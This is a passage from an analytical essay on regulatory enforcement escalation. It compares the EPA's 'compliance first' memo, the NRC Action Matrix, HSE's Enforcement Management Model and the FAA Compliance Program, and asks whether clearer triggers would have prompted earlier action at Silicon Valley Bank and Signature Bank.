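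The traditional remedies are to rotate inspectors and limit their discretion, but both make it harder to build trust. Ayres and Braithwaite propose instead to bring in a third party, such as a trade union or an environmental group, which they call tripartism. The group would see everything the regulator sees, sit in on negotiations, and be able to sue the firm if the regulator did not. Union safety representatives in most Australian states already had similar powers. Tripartism would be harder to arrange in chemical security because the regulator's files describe each site's weak points.

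Some critics object to the negotiation itself. *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance* (Parker 2021) describes Steve Tombs and David Whyte's argument that the pyramid tends to turn a real political conflict between business and the public into a technical discussion. Parker replies that the theory always envisaged outside groups taking part. This is true of the book, but a regulator can easily adopt the pyramid and leave those groups out.

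Large firms probably gain most from case-by-case leniency. They can afford to fight in court, and an agency that relies on looking invincible has good reason to avoid a case it might lose. Closing a large plant also does more damage to the local economy. Heyes and Rickman offer another explanation of the Harrington paradox: the agency tolerates violations in some contexts in return for better compliance in others. A firm with a dozen sites has much more to trade than a firm with one.

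Even an honest and independent regulator may keep putting off a costly sanction. Suppose that a major leak at the ammonia plant would do £1 billion of harm, and that the worn valve raises the yearly chance of one from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The valve then adds £900,000 of expected harm a year, or £75,000 a month. If shutting the tank until the plant fits a new valve would cost £2 million, an official who considers only the next month will grant another month. Each later extension will seem reasonable on the same grounds, but after 27 months the total expected harm from the delay will exceed the cost of the shutdown. If the plant's managers understand how the official decides, they have no reason to buy a valve.

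One solution is for regulators to decide in advance how they will respond to noncompliance. Ayres and Braithwaite compare mandatory punishment to an army that burns the bridges behind it so that the enemy knows it cannot retreat. But a regulator will sometimes have good reason to wait. As a compromise, the rules can set a default step and let an official grant more time if they record a justification.

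Leniency in the form of lower penalties can also backfire. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), in *Profitable Misconduct*, show that when deterrence is already weak, reducing penalties for firms that report themselves or set up compliance programmes can make misconduct more profitable and increase the harm. Friendly inspectors may still learn more, but a regulator should check whether breaking the rules would have been profitable even with the reduced penalty. *Follow-Up Enforcement* (2021), an article about US corporate settlements, adds that firms get the lower penalty immediately, in exchange for later reforms that may not work.

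### Do regulators actually escalate?

Researchers have rarely tested responsive regulation as a whole. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, measured how firms saw a regulator's reactions to them over the course of an investigation. They found little evidence of tit for tat. Where it did occur, they found a small amount of evidence that it changed firms' behaviour, but none that it changed their attitudes. They also looked for a gentler version based on restorative justice, which relies on dialogue and repairing the harm. This version appeared to improve attitudes but not behaviour.

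These results are awkward for Ayres and Braithwaite, who hoped that a single strategy would work both on firms that care about money and on firms that care about doing right. The results don't refute the theory, because regulators seldom use the strategy and so it has been tested little. But they weaken the case of any regulator that cites the pyramid to defend its patience, since the theory predicts good results from an agency that escalates when persuasion fails, and few firms in the study seem to have dealt with such an agency.

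Mascini and Van Wijk (2009), in *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority*, used observations, interviews and a survey to study what hinders responsive regulation. Inspectors handled comparable cases in different styles, and obstacles often kept them from using the style they thought best. Firms also tended to see inspectors as more coercive than the inspectors intended. Tit for tat requires each side to respond sensibly to the other's move, and neither can if the inspector thinks she is giving friendly advice but the manager hears a threat.

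Defenders of the theory have replied in two ways. One is to add to the factors regulators should consider. *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2007) recommends considering the firm's way of thinking, the wider institutions, the performance of the whole regime and the logic of each enforcement tool, as well as the firm's attitude. This is sensible advice, but every extra factor gives inspectors another reason to treat two similar plants differently, and makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the difference was justified.

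The other reply is to give inspectors more guidance. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020), a review of the evidence, concludes that front-line staff need guidance documents, training or both to handle the extra discretion, and that without them enforcement may become inconsistent or favour some firms over others. The OECD endorses responsive enforcement in its toolkit for inspectors, but also asks whether the law limits their discretion and holds them accountable for how they use it. This reply seems stronger, because the Dutch inspectors struggled partly for lack of a shared idea of what a given case required.

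### The EPA's "compliance first" policy

The EPA, like the US aviation regulator, has put its preference for cooperation in writing. On 5 December 2025, its acting head of enforcement, Craig Pritzlaff (2025), issued the memorandum *Reinforcing a “Compliance First” Orientation for Compliance Assurance and Civil Enforcement Activities*. He told all civil enforcement staff to start by asking how to achieve compliance as quickly and efficiently as possible. He argued that the agency had sometimes demanded more than the law required, which dragged out negotiations, and that long investigations could let violations continue. The memorandum gives no figures for how often either happened.

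Staff are to offer training and technical help, encourage firms to find and fix their own violations, and avoid surprises by telling firms what will happen after each milestone. If informal methods cannot achieve rapid compliance, formal enforcement "may be necessary". Some cases may call for it immediately:

- emergencies that involve significant harm to health and the environment
- serious, blatant, or knowing and repeated violations that suggest a complete disregard for the law
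- refusals to hand over necessary records or let inspectors in

These exceptions resemble the upper part of the pyramid, and the one for repeated violations requires the EPA to keep track of earlier violations. But the memorandum sets no time limit after which the EPA must move from informal efforts to an order or a fine. The EPA's existing policies for particular programmes stay in use for now, and Pritzlaff promised a single document that would sort violations into those that need formal enforcement, informal enforcement or a field warning. That document could bring the policy closer to an escalation procedure, particularly if it also specified when a case should move from one category to the next.

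The memorandum's approval rules currently apply mostly to officials who want to be tougher. Staff need permission from the head of enforcement to negotiate for third-party audits or for remedies that go beyond clear legal requirements, but not to continue informal measures that are not working. An escalation procedure with recorded deviations would instead require a signature from the official who wants to wait. The memorandum also creates no legal rights, so a family living beside a plant could not use it to make the EPA act.

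## How does a written escalation procedure work?

The EPA's memorandum tells staff to start with cooperation but not when to give up on it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also puts cooperation first, but it lists the conduct that does not qualify for it. The NRC and the UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE) have written down much more than the EPA, including how to measure a violation, the normal response to it and how an official may depart from that response. But neither has a general time limit after which an unrepaired fault must lead to a harsher measure.

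### Two ways of rating a nuclear violation

The NRC's older system gives each violation a severity level, from IV for minor violations to I for the most significant. According to Morgan Lewis, the NRC usually treats level IV violations as "noncited", meaning it records them without sending the operator a formal notice.

For reactors, the NRC also rates inspection findings by their importance to safety. Green means very low, White low, Yellow moderate and Red high. Under the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), a chapter of its inspection manual, these colours determine how closely the agency oversees a plant. The NRC still assigns severity levels to violations that were wilful, hindered its work or had actual safety consequences, because a risk rating alone cannot capture these factors. For example, forging a maintenance record may add little to the risk of a meltdown, but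 a regulator that depends on such records cannot ignore it. One incident can receive both a colour and a severity level.

Under the severity system, staff must consider a follow-up inspection if an operator commits another violation of the same kind, such as a second wilful one, within 12 months. They should record their reasons even if they decide against an inspection.

### From colours to responses

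The NRC uses a table called the Action Matrix to determine its response from the colours of inspection findings and performance indicators. The performance indicators are safety statistics that operators submit every quarter.

| Column | What puts a reactor there | What the NRC normally does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green ratings, or White findings that the operator identified itself | Routine inspections |
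| 2 | Any other White ratings | An extra inspection of how the operator has explained and corrected the problem |
| 3 | One Yellow rating | A broader inspection, then a public meeting with a senior regional official |
| 4 | Two or more Yellow ratings, or one Red | A still broader inspection, a letter recording what the operator has promised to do, and a meeting with the commissioners, normally within six months |
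| 5 | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the operator can or will protect the public | An order to shut down |

There is also a separate column for reactors that have already shut down because of serious problems.

A single Red finding puts a reactor straight into Column 4, so a reactor does not have to pass through the columns in order. In this respect the matrix differs from the enforcement pyramid. It is closer to Harrington's model, because a bad rating brings heavier inspection and the operator can return to lighter inspection by improving its performance.

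A White, Yellow or Red finding counts until the operator passes the extra inspection, however long that takes. If a performance indicator returns to Green before then, the NRC opens a substitute finding of the original colour so that the plant stays at the same level of oversight. Appealing against a rating does not suspend it.

A delay in rating a finding does little to help the operator, because the finding counts from the start of the quarter in which the operator heard about it. Suppose a reactor has a Yellow finding left over from last year and passes the extra inspection in mid-February. In March, inspectors tell the operator about a second problem, which the NRC rates Yellow in late June. The second finding counts from 1 January, so it overlaps with the first, and the reactor enters Column 4 even though the operator had fixed the first problem before the NRC rated the second.

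Leaving Column 4 takes longer. The operator must meet every condition for leaving set out in the letter, even after the NRC has closed the original findings. The NRC notes that real improvement at such plants typically takes more than several quarters. For up to two years after a plant leaves Column 4, the NRC can carry out extra inspections to check that the improvements last.

The matrix mainly escalates scrutiny. As performance gets worse, inspections become broader and more senior officials attend the meetings. In Column 4 the NRC must send the letter, but it only has to consider stronger measures, such as a binding order. A shutdown order is compulsory in Column 5, but no number of Red findings puts a plant there automatically. A plant enters Column 5 only if senior officials judge that they have lost confidence in the operator, perhaps because its managers have repeatedly failed to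 stop serious problems from recurring. The matrix is therefore most precise about mild responses and leaves shutdown, the most expensive response, largely to judgement.

The NRC also counts small lapses that would not move a plant between columns. Every six months it looks back over a year of findings. If at least 20 involved human performance, or at least 12 involved failures to find and fix problems, it reports a "theme" to the operator. If the theme appears in three consecutive assessments, the NRC opens a formal issue and must follow it up. This helps the NRC keep track of minor lapses, although an operator could have 19 findings about human performance every year without triggering the rule.

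### How officials depart from the matrix

The matrix sometimes calls for the wrong response, for example when the rating method was not designed for that type of finding. Officials can then ask for a deviation, which may make the response stronger or weaker. The NRC's *ROP Action Matrix Deviations* describes such cases as rare.

A regional office that wants to deviate from the matrix writes a memorandum describing the operator's problems, the response the matrix requires, the alternative the office proposes and its reasons. The head of the NRC's reactor office must agree. Only the Executive Director for Operations, the agency's top staff official, can approve the request, and the Executive Director must then inform the commissioners. The NRC sends the signed memorandum to the operator and makes it public, except for sensitive security information. Staff must then examine why the deviation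 was necessary and whether the rules should change.

The NRC's procedure is a recorded deviation in nearly every respect. Unlike the approval rules in the EPA's memorandum, it also applies to officials who want to be lenient. A deviation cannot move a plant to another column of the Action Matrix, so an official who wants fewer inspections must ask for them openly. But this gives a lenient official a reason to argue earlier, over the colour of a finding, because no deviation is needed if the NRC rates a borderline finding Green instead of White.

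Some lenient decisions fall outside the definition of a deviation, so the number of approved deviations understates how often officials use their discretion. For example, if an operator looks for old design faults and finds one, the NRC can leave it out when determining the plant's column. Normal checks must have been unlikely to reveal the fault, the operator must correct it within a reasonable time, and it must not reflect a weakness in how the plant is run now. A divisional director can approve this exception, which gives operators a reason to look for hidden faults. The NRC still inspects the repair.

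### Notices of enforcement discretion

The NRC's strictest deadlines are in the technical specifications of each reactor licence, which limit how long a reactor may run while particular safety equipment is out of service. If the operator cannot repair the equipment in time, it must normally shut the reactor down.

Suppose the limit for a pump is 72 hours and the spare part will arrive after 80. A shutdown also carries some risk, because it disturbs a reactor that is running steadily. The operator can ask for a notice of enforcement discretion and explain why a few more hours would be safe. If the NRC agrees, it specifies the extra time and puts its reasons in writing. The NRC's *History of Enforcement Policy* dates its policy statement on these notices to March 1993.

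Here the NRC has a nearly complete escalation procedure. The failed pump is the trigger, the 72 hours are the remedy period, shutdown is the default step and the notice is the recorded deviation. The operator must ask for more time before the limit runs out, whereas a chemical facility under CFATS could miss its date and negotiate afterwards. The limits work partly because engineers can study each piece of equipment in advance and estimate how long the reactor can safely run without it. A regulator of a newer technology may not know enough to set such a precise limit.

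### What the NRC changed in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the commissioners considered revising the enforcement policy. Crowell (2025), in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-24-0009*, welcomed the effort to tie severity levels more closely to risk. He accepted that staff need some discretion but wrote that similar violations should ideally have consistent outcomes.

The revised policy took effect in February 2026, more than five years after the agency asked for comments. The NRC (2026) removed the policy's verbal descriptions of the colours, rewrote several examples of violations at each severity level, and added a section on storage sites for spent fuel. According to Morgan Lewis' *SECY-24-0009 Explained* (2025), the new examples for storage sites should help staff deal with violations there more consistently. The NRC names three organisations that commented, all from the nuclear industry.

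The May 2026 changes to the Action Matrix probably matter more. White findings that operators identify themselves no longer move a plant out of Column 1. The operator must still analyse and correct the problem, but the NRC reviews this work as part of its routine inspections. This rewards operators for finding their own faults. However, the NRC no longer carries out a dedicated inspection of these faults, though it still considers them more serious than Green.

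The NRC also revised the criteria for Columns 2, 3 and 4. Under the current wording, a plant with ten White findings is in the same column as a plant with one. If several White findings concern the same area of safety, the operator should look for a common cause, but only a Yellow or Red rating moves the plant to a higher column. Column 4 still has "Repetitive" in its name, although its entry criteria no longer mention repetition. Officials would need a deviation or some other power to respond more strongly to a long run of White findings.

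In July, the NRC revised its staff manual to match the new policy, according to its *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026). It also added a "graded approach" to the panels where staff discuss enforcement cases, to make the panels more efficient.

### Measuring the gap between actual and required risk

Inspectors at HSE, which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, follow the *Enforcement Management Model (EMM)*. An inspector first asks whether anyone is at risk of serious injury. If so, the inspector can ban the activity or seize the dangerous equipment before working through the rest of the model.

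The inspector then compares the actual risk with the risk that would remain if the firm obeyed the law. HSE calls the difference the risk gap. It depends on how bad the harm could be, how likely it is and how many people it could affect. The inspector judges what could happen, so a firm's good luck so far does not reduce the gap.

One of HSE's examples is a lathe with an unguarded rotating bar. The bar could kill a worker who touched it, and the inspector judges such an accident probable. The law requires a guard that would reduce the likelihood to nil. In HSE's table, the risk gap is therefore extreme, the largest of four sizes.

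Next the inspector considers how clear the firm's duty was. A standard is "defined" if it appears in legislation, an approved code or a licence condition. It is "established" if it comes from well-known published guidance, and "interpretative" if inspectors must work it out from general principles. The size of the gap and the type of standard together determine the expected response.

| Risk gap | Defined standard | Established standard | Interpretative standard |
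|---|---|---|---|
| **Extreme** | Improvement notice, and consider prosecution | Improvement notice, and consider prosecution | Improvement notice |
| **Substantial** | Improvement notice | Improvement notice | Letter |
| **Moderate** | Improvement notice | Letter | Letter |
| **Nominal** | Verbal warning | Verbal warning | Verbal warning |

An improvement notice is a legal demand to correct a fault by a certain date. The table sets a more lenient response where the law was obscure. This seems fair to the firm, but workers face the same danger whether or not their employer could have known the standard.

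HSE has a separate table for firms that need its permission to operate. If a firm breaches its conditions and the risk gap is extreme or substantial, HSE is expected to revoke or refuse permission or issue a formal direction. If the gap is extreme, the inspector should also consider prosecution. A moderate gap normally leads to a change in the conditions.

The inspector then adjusts the expected response for seven factors specific to the firm:

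- earlier incidents of a similar kind
- earlier enforcement on the same issue
- whether the firm broke the law to save money
- how much harm it actually caused
- its inspection record
- the general state of the site
- whether the inspector trusts it to comply

These normally confirm the response or move it up or down one level, for instance from an improvement notice to a letter. Even a verbal warning counts as earlier enforcement.

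Finally, the inspector considers the public interest, including whether the response will protect vulnerable people, produce lasting compliance and have the right effect on other firms. If strict enforcement would close a workplace over a nominal or moderate risk gap, the inspector should consider the effect on employees. HSE suggests asking whether the decision could be justified at a public inquiry.

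If the final decision differs from the model's, the inspector must record why. The inspector reviews the decision with a line manager after an investigation, but alone after an ordinary inspection. HSE also samples decisions to check that they are consistent. An HSE inspector therefore needs much less approval to depart from the expected response than an NRC regional office does.

HSE intends this flexibility. HSE's *The Enforcement Management Model (EMM)* calls the model a guide that inspectors do not have to follow as a strict set of rules. The full document adds that a linear model cannot capture every complication and should not constrain inspectors. The model is therefore better described as a structured way of making and explaining a judgement than as an escalation procedure. A manager can use it to check whether an inspector overestimated the risk or was too generous about the firm's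 record.

### The British nuclear version

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses British nuclear sites, has adapted the model. Its *Enforcement Management Model (EMM)* follows much the same order. Inspectors first deal with matters of evident concern. They then compare the risk with a benchmark, find a "baseline enforcement level", and adjust it for the operator's record and wider considerations.

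When ONR introduced a revised version in 2019, its chief inspector told nuclear operators that his teams would meet them to explain it (Foy, 2019). These meetings should make escalation more effective, since a threat works best if the operator knows about it in advance. In the most serious cases, according to ONR, an approval officer separate from the investigator decides after the investigation whether to take the case to court, and must record any advice received. The decision is therefore not left to an inspector who has worked with the same managers for years.

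### One broken pump, two procedures

For example, a backup cooling pump might have a worn bearing. It starts when tested but could stop after a few hours. The operator promised to replace the bearing by 1 March, and the regulator extended the deadline to 1 June. On 10 June an inspector finds the old bearing still in place.

Suppose first that the pump is at an American reactor and is just reliable enough to count as working; otherwise, the technical specifications would normally require a repair or a shutdown within a short time. The NRC rates the problem White and does not accept that the operator identified it. The plant enters Column 2, effective 1 April, and the NRC schedules an extra inspection.

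If the operator has still not fixed the pump when the inspectors return in October, the finding stays open and the inspectors plan another visit. The plant does not move to Column 3 just because the operator has missed another date. The NRC can cite the operator separately for failing to correct a known fault, but if that violation is also White, the plant stays in Column 2.

The missed deadlines could still matter in other ways, though each would require somebody at the NRC to make a new judgement. A fault that lasts for months exposes the public to more risk than one that lasts for days, which may support a Yellow rating. If managers deliberately ignored the deadline, the NRC could treat the violation as wilful and give it a severity level, and possibly a fine. A pattern of broken promises might eventually help put the plant in Column 5.

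Now suppose a similar pump is at a British chemical plant that needs HSE's permission to operate, and the permission requires the pump to be sound. The inspector sees no immediate danger but judges the risk gap substantial. The expected response is a formal direction, or even the loss of permission. The earlier warnings count against the firm and might also lead to a prosecution.

The consequence of missing the June deadline depends on how HSE set it. If the date was in an improvement notice, HSE would normally expect to prosecute, because the firm would have disobeyed a legal demand. Applying the model might not lead to prosecution, because it deals mainly with the size of the risk, so HSE tells inspectors to check such cases against its general enforcement policy. If the inspector had extended the deadline by letter, missing it would count only as part of the firm's record.

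HSE's procedure looks harsher in this example because it quickly reaches measures with legal force, while the NRC's mainly leads to more inspections. But the NRC's response is easier to predict once the agency has chosen a colour. Two HSE inspectors could disagree about the size of the gap, the firm's attitude and the public interest, so one might send a letter where the other would prosecute.

In both countries, missing a second deadline has a definite consequence only if the date is in a binding document, such as a reactor's technical specifications or an improvement notice. Otherwise an official has to decide when to stop waiting. A regulator that wants deadlines to matter should put the new date in a binding document whenever it grants an extension.

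### Cooperation first in aviation

The FAA oversees airlines, pilots and repair companies, among others. In 2015 it adopted the policy now called the Compliance Program, which is based on the premise that many violations come from simple mistakes, flawed procedures, misunderstandings or lack of skill. In these cases, FAA staff normally work with the person or company to find the cause and correct it, for example through counselling, retraining or a better procedure. They document the correction and check that it has worked.

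The FAA turns to legal enforcement, such as a fine or certificate suspension, when somebody breaks a rule intentionally or recklessly, or creates an unacceptable risk to safety. It can also do so when somebody is unwilling or unable to correct the problem, or keeps repeating it. An airline can therefore expect help if it misreads a maintenance instruction, but not if it knowingly flies an aircraft with an overdue repair.

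The FAA first considers the operator's state of mind, whereas the NRC and HSE start mainly with risk. The FAA's approach suits a regulator that wants pilots and mechanics to admit mistakes, but intentions are hard to prove, and an airline that broke a rule to save money has an incentive to call it a misunderstanding. A record of earlier corrections helps, because a misunderstanding is less believable when the airline has already been corrected for it.

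GAO's 2020 audit of the programme, GAO-20-642, found that five years after changing its approach to enforcement across a whole industry, the FAA had not evaluated whether the change was achieving its goals. GAO recommended that it do so. The FAA would need to know whether people who received counselling or retraining broke fewer rules afterwards than similar people who received penalties. A fall in the number of fines would not show this, because the policy was meant to replace many fines with cooperation. Like the audit of CFATS, GAO's findings do not show that leniency made anyone less safe.

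### The three procedures compared

| | NRC Action Matrix | HSE model | FAA Compliance Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | The colour of a finding or performance indicator | The gap between actual and required risk, and how clear the standard was | A violation, sorted mainly by intent, risk and willingness to correct it |
| **Remedy period** | No general limit; the finding counts until the operator passes an extra inspection | Set case by case; an improvement notice gives a binding date | Set case by case |
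| **Default step** | A broader inspection in Columns 2 to 4, and a shutdown order in Column 5 | Anything from a verbal warning to revocation, depending on the gap | Counselling, training or better procedures; legal enforcement for excluded conduct |
| **Who may deviate** | Only the Executive Director for Operations | The inspector, with a line manager's input after an investigation | No separate approval for leniency; staff judge whether the conduct qualifies |
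| **What is recorded** | A signed memorandum with reasons, normally public, and a review of the causes | The reasons for departing from the expected response | The correction, and whether it worked |

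## Would clearer triggers have brought earlier action at the banks that failed in 2023?

Nuclear and safety regulators mostly leave officials to decide when an operator has taken too long to repair a fault. US banks also need a licence, called a charter, and in the decade before 1991 open-ended forbearance let insolvent lenders stay open for years. Since 1991, however, Congress has required regulators to take harsher steps as a bank's capital falls. These mandatory triggers were in force when two large banks failed in March 2023.

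### From forbearance to prompt corrective action

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took in deposits and lent the money as long-term mortgages, mostly at fixed rates. When interest rates soared around 1980, many thrifts had to pay savers more than they earned on old mortgages, and their debts exceeded the true value of their assets. Closing all the insolvent thrifts would have cost more than their deposit insurer had. Congress and the regulators instead lowered capital requirements, loosened accounting rules and let them keep operating in the hope that they would recover. Some did, but the crisis eventually cost taxpayers more than $100 billion.

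Waiting was risky because the owners of an insolvent lender have little left to lose. Suppose a thrift is $10 million short. If the regulator closes it today, the insurer pays $10 million. If the thrift stays open, its owners might invest in a venture with a one in five chance of gaining $20 million and a four in five chance of losing the same amount. This is a bad investment, but the owners are left with $10 million if it succeeds, and the insurer pays $30 million if it fails. The insurer's expected bill rises from $10 million to $24 million.

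Much of this leniency came through published rule changes, so it was not all informal, but no rule set a deadline for action.

Congress created a written trigger in 1991 with a system called prompt corrective action. It relies on capital, the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners and absorbs losses before depositors or the insurer do. Regulators sort banks into five categories by how much capital they have. GAO's audit *Bank Supervision* (March 2024) describes how the restrictions tighten as a bank drops through the categories. Regulators can, for example, make a weak bank dismiss its directors. Once a bank reaches the lowest category, the regulator normally has 90 days to close it or document why another action would work better. Falling capital is thus the trigger, closure is the default, and the documented alternative is a recorded deviation.

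GAO concluded that prompt corrective action had not achieved a principal goal, preventing widespread losses to the insurance fund, and that it and others had been reporting weaknesses since the 1990s. However, the losses that occurred do not show how large they would have been without the law. Some banks may have raised capital to avoid crossing a threshold, and regulators may have closed others sooner than they would have in the 1980s. To measure the law's effect, researchers would have to compare banks affected by the thresholds with similar banks that were not.

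GAO's explanation for the weakness, that capital can be slow to reflect trouble, is more persuasive than its overall verdict. Suppose a bank has $8 million of capital and $100 million of assets, including $50 million in ten-year bonds that pay 1.5% a year. If market rates rise to 4%, the bonds will fetch only about $40 million. The bank has lost $10 million, more than its capital. But if it plans to hold the bonds until they mature, accounting rules let it keep them on its books at $50 million, and its reported capital stays at $8 million. The loss becomes visible only when depositors want their money back and the bank has to sell the bonds.

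### Two banks with plenty of capital

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served start-ups and the venture capital firms that funded them. Signature Bank, in New York, lent mainly against commercial property before it moved into private equity and digital assets. Between 2019 and 2021, SVB's assets grew by 198% and Signature's by 134%, compared with a median of 33% at 19 similar banks. Both relied heavily on deposits above the $250,000 insurance limit, whose owners have the most reason to withdraw them at the first sign of trouble. SVB had also bought long-term securities that lost value as interest rates rose. State regulators closed SVB on 10 March 2023 and Signature two days later.

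The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund, first estimated the cost at $22.5 billion. GAO's second *Bank Supervision* audit, published in November 2024, put the fund's net loss at $3.2 billion. The difference probably reflects a special charge on other banks to recover most of the cost.

Prompt corrective action played no part in either case until it was too late. At the end of 2022, SVB's parent company had core capital equal to 12% of its risk-weighted assets, which was above average for banks of its size. Signature had 10%, and both exceeded the requirement. The law's triggers were based on capital, but the banks' weaknesses were in liquidity (the ability to pay out cash on demand) and risk management.

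The regulators had noticed these weaknesses. Examiners at the Federal Reserve (the Fed), SVB's main federal regulator, issued written findings called "matters requiring attention", some of which required immediate attention.

| Year | New findings at SVB | Findings on liquidity or risk management |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 10 | 2 |
| 2019 | 14 | 3 |
| 2020 | 9 | 0 |
| 2021 | 19 | 6 |
| 2022 | 15 | 4 |

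GAO checked a sample of these findings and concluded that examiners had explained clearly what SVB needed to correct. But the Fed did not start an enforcement action until July 2022, and it was still working on that action when the bank failed eight months later. The planned action was only an "informal" one, which in banking usually means a written promise by the bank to improve.

### Would a threshold have helped at Silicon Valley Bank?

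The Fed had written guidance on escalation. Examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and the Fed generally uses informal actions for banks rated 3 and formal ones for those rated 4 or 5. The rating is a judgement, and researchers have found that state and federal examiners rate the same banks differently. The Fed downgraded SVB only in August 2022.

The guidance also lists ten factors to consider, including the number of open findings, how much they matter to the bank's safety, and whether managers have corrected earlier problems on time. The tenth is any other circumstance that warrants action. At the end of 2019, SVB had 17 open findings, which Fed officials told GAO was three times the average for banks in its supervisory group. Because none of the factors has a numerical threshold, an examiner could not tell from the guidance whether 17 was too many.

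If the Fed had set a limit of ten open findings, for example, SVB would have exceeded it more than three years before it failed, and before much of its growth. This is the best evidence that a measurable trigger would have brought earlier action. However, only three of the 17 findings concerned liquidity or risk management, so an enforcement action in early 2020 might have dealt mostly with other matters. Examiners that year still thought SVB's stress tests showed ample liquidity, although the tests revealed little about a crisis lasting 30 days or less. The examiners did not describe the bank's liquidity planning as having "foundational shortcomings" until 2021.

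A time limit might have done less to bring earlier action. A rule requiring escalation after a year would have applied to the 2019 findings on liquidity and risk management only if SVB had still not corrected them in 2020. For the six findings of 2021, the deadline would have fallen in 2022, when the Fed began its action anyway.

The Fed also needed a deadline for completing enforcement actions. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the third federal bank regulator, aims to present a proposed action within 180 days of starting the examination or other review that uncovered the problem. According to GAO, the Fed had no such limit for complex cases, and it took about ten months after downgrading another large bank to take informal action. If the Fed had given itself 180 days from July 2022, SVB would have received a proposed action by late January 2023, weeks before it closed,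 and could hardly have rebuilt its finances in that time. The Fed points out that it must coordinate with state regulators, whom it cannot bind to a timetable.

Examiners may also have had too little to enforce. The OCC has had binding standards on risk management for large national banks since 2014, but the Fed had only guidance for the state-chartered banks it supervised. In 2021, the Fed adopted a rule against bringing enforcement actions for failure to follow guidance. GAO thinks this may have contributed to the delay. Fed officials replied that they could already act against any "unsafe or unsound practice". They were legally correct, but an examiner can make a case more easily by citing a specific standard.

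### Signature Bank and the duty to consider

Signature provides a clearer test because its regulator, the FDIC, later adopted a time limit. In 2018 the FDIC told Signature to improve its liquidity stress tests and its plan for raising cash in an emergency. In the 2019 examination cycle, it lowered the bank's liquidity rating from 2 to 3, and it issued 18 more recommendations on liquidity that year. Some of the 2018 recommendations were still open when Signature failed, one day after the FDIC took its first enforcement action against the bank.

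In August 2023 the FDIC issued new instructions that require examiners to consider an enforcement action if a bank has not corrected a "matter requiring board attention" by the end of an examination cycle, usually 12 to 18 months. An examiner who thinks escalation is unnecessary must send written reasons to regional managers, who decide. Ordinary recommendations that remain open should become matters requiring board attention.

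GAO asked what would have happened at Signature under these instructions. Examiners would have had to consider escalation as early as 2019, but they could have decided against it. The first step might also have been mild, because the liquidity findings that GAO cites were recommendations. These recommendations would have gone to Signature's board in 2019, and examiners would have had to consider enforcement only after another cycle.

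Having to justify each extension in writing would have made it harder for the examiners to defend repeated delays in escalating. In 2019 they could have written that the bank had plenty of capital and was working on its plans. But they would have had to write something similar in 2020, 2021 and 2022, with the earlier extensions already in the file, and a regional manager would have had to accept it each time. A duty only to reconsider the problem might have added little, because the examiners had already downgraded the bank's liquidity and knew the main facts.

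FDIC officials told GAO that they planned to make escalation an expected step. If that expectation had already been in place, Signature would very probably have faced stronger measures before 2023. A mandatory time limit would very probably also have brought earlier action. Earlier action might have reduced the damage, but it might not have saved Signature, because a bank with a good plan for raising emergency cash can still lose its deposits faster than the plan allows.

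### The case against automatic triggers

Fed officials told GAO that their ten factors were a deliberate choice, because examiners need to adapt to each bank and more specific criteria would leave little room for interpretation when new risks emerge. FDIC officials saw benefits in triggers not based on capital, but warned that the factors behind past crises might not matter in the next one. Prompt corrective action illustrates their point, since Congress designed it after the thrift crisis and it did not detect the weaknesses of 2023.

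A trigger can also change behaviour for the worse. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress told the Fed to write rules, based partly on liquidity, for intervening earlier at large financial firms. The Fed proposed some in 2012 but never finalized them. Fed officials told GAO that a bank should spend its cash reserves in a crisis, but may hoard them if falling below a fixed ratio brings a penalty. They were also wary of triggers based on market prices, because traders who knew which price would set off a penalty could try to move the market.

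A third difficulty is the number of false alarms. GAO estimated that banks under continuous supervision, mostly large ones, took more than two years to close about a fifth of their findings from the FDIC and over a quarter of those from the Fed and OCC. Most of these banks did not fail. If every finding still open after one cycle automatically led to an enforcement action, regulators would have to prepare many more actions, and might respond by issuing fewer findings or closing them too early.

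How long a finding stays open also depends partly on the regulator's own speed. American Banker's *Fed examiners were 'untimely' in closing supervisory findings* describes an inspector general's report on the Fed's supervision of large banks. Examiners took several months to check repairs that banks had already submitted, partly because several teams had to approve each closure. A sensible time limit would stop the clock when the bank submits its evidence and start a second one for the examiner.

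These are good arguments against punishing a bank automatically, but much weaker ones against making officials decide by a fixed date and record their reasons, because officials would keep their discretion. In a report that GAO cites, the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, also takes a middle position, that rules should set a minimum and supervisors should use judgement to deal with risks the rules miss.

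The Fed agreed in 2024 to clarify its escalation procedures and add measurable criteria. Fed staff were still evaluating those procedures on 7 August 2026, according to the online follow-up to GAO's March 2024 audit, *Bank Supervision*. GAO had also asked Congress to consider triggers based on risks other than capital, but Congress had not acted by February 2026.

### Who can see all the open findings?

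In its November audit, GAO found that the FDIC centrally tracked matters requiring board attention but not ordinary recommendations. When GAO asked for data on the recommendations, FDIC staff had to compile it by hand from examiners' spreadsheets. For smaller banks, they would have had to extract it from the examination documents.

The lack of a central record of recommendations undermines the FDIC's instructions of August 2023, because headquarters cannot tell whether examiners are escalating overdue recommendations or forgetting about them. The time limit applies to recommendations as well, and examiners first raised Signature's liquidity problems as recommendations. An FDIC analyst also told GAO that the missing record made it harder to spot the same weakness at several banks.

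A register is not enough by itself, however. The Fed tracked all its findings centrally, and SVB's were in the system.

GAO also found that managers could change findings before they reached the bank. It interviewed FDIC examiners of four institutions, and examiners of two said managers had substantially changed or deleted findings without their input. If a manager deletes a finding, any trigger tied to it will not operate. At the Fed and OCC, managers, examiners and specialists meet to discuss findings at large banks before they are finalised.

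### A written rule that restrains examiners

On 27 August 2026 the OCC and FDIC issued a joint rule, effective 2 November, that restricts when their examiners can make a formal finding. The Fed is not part of it, so the rule will cover banks like Signature but not banks like SVB. According to the OCC's bulletin to banks, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), the agencies want examiners to put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation.

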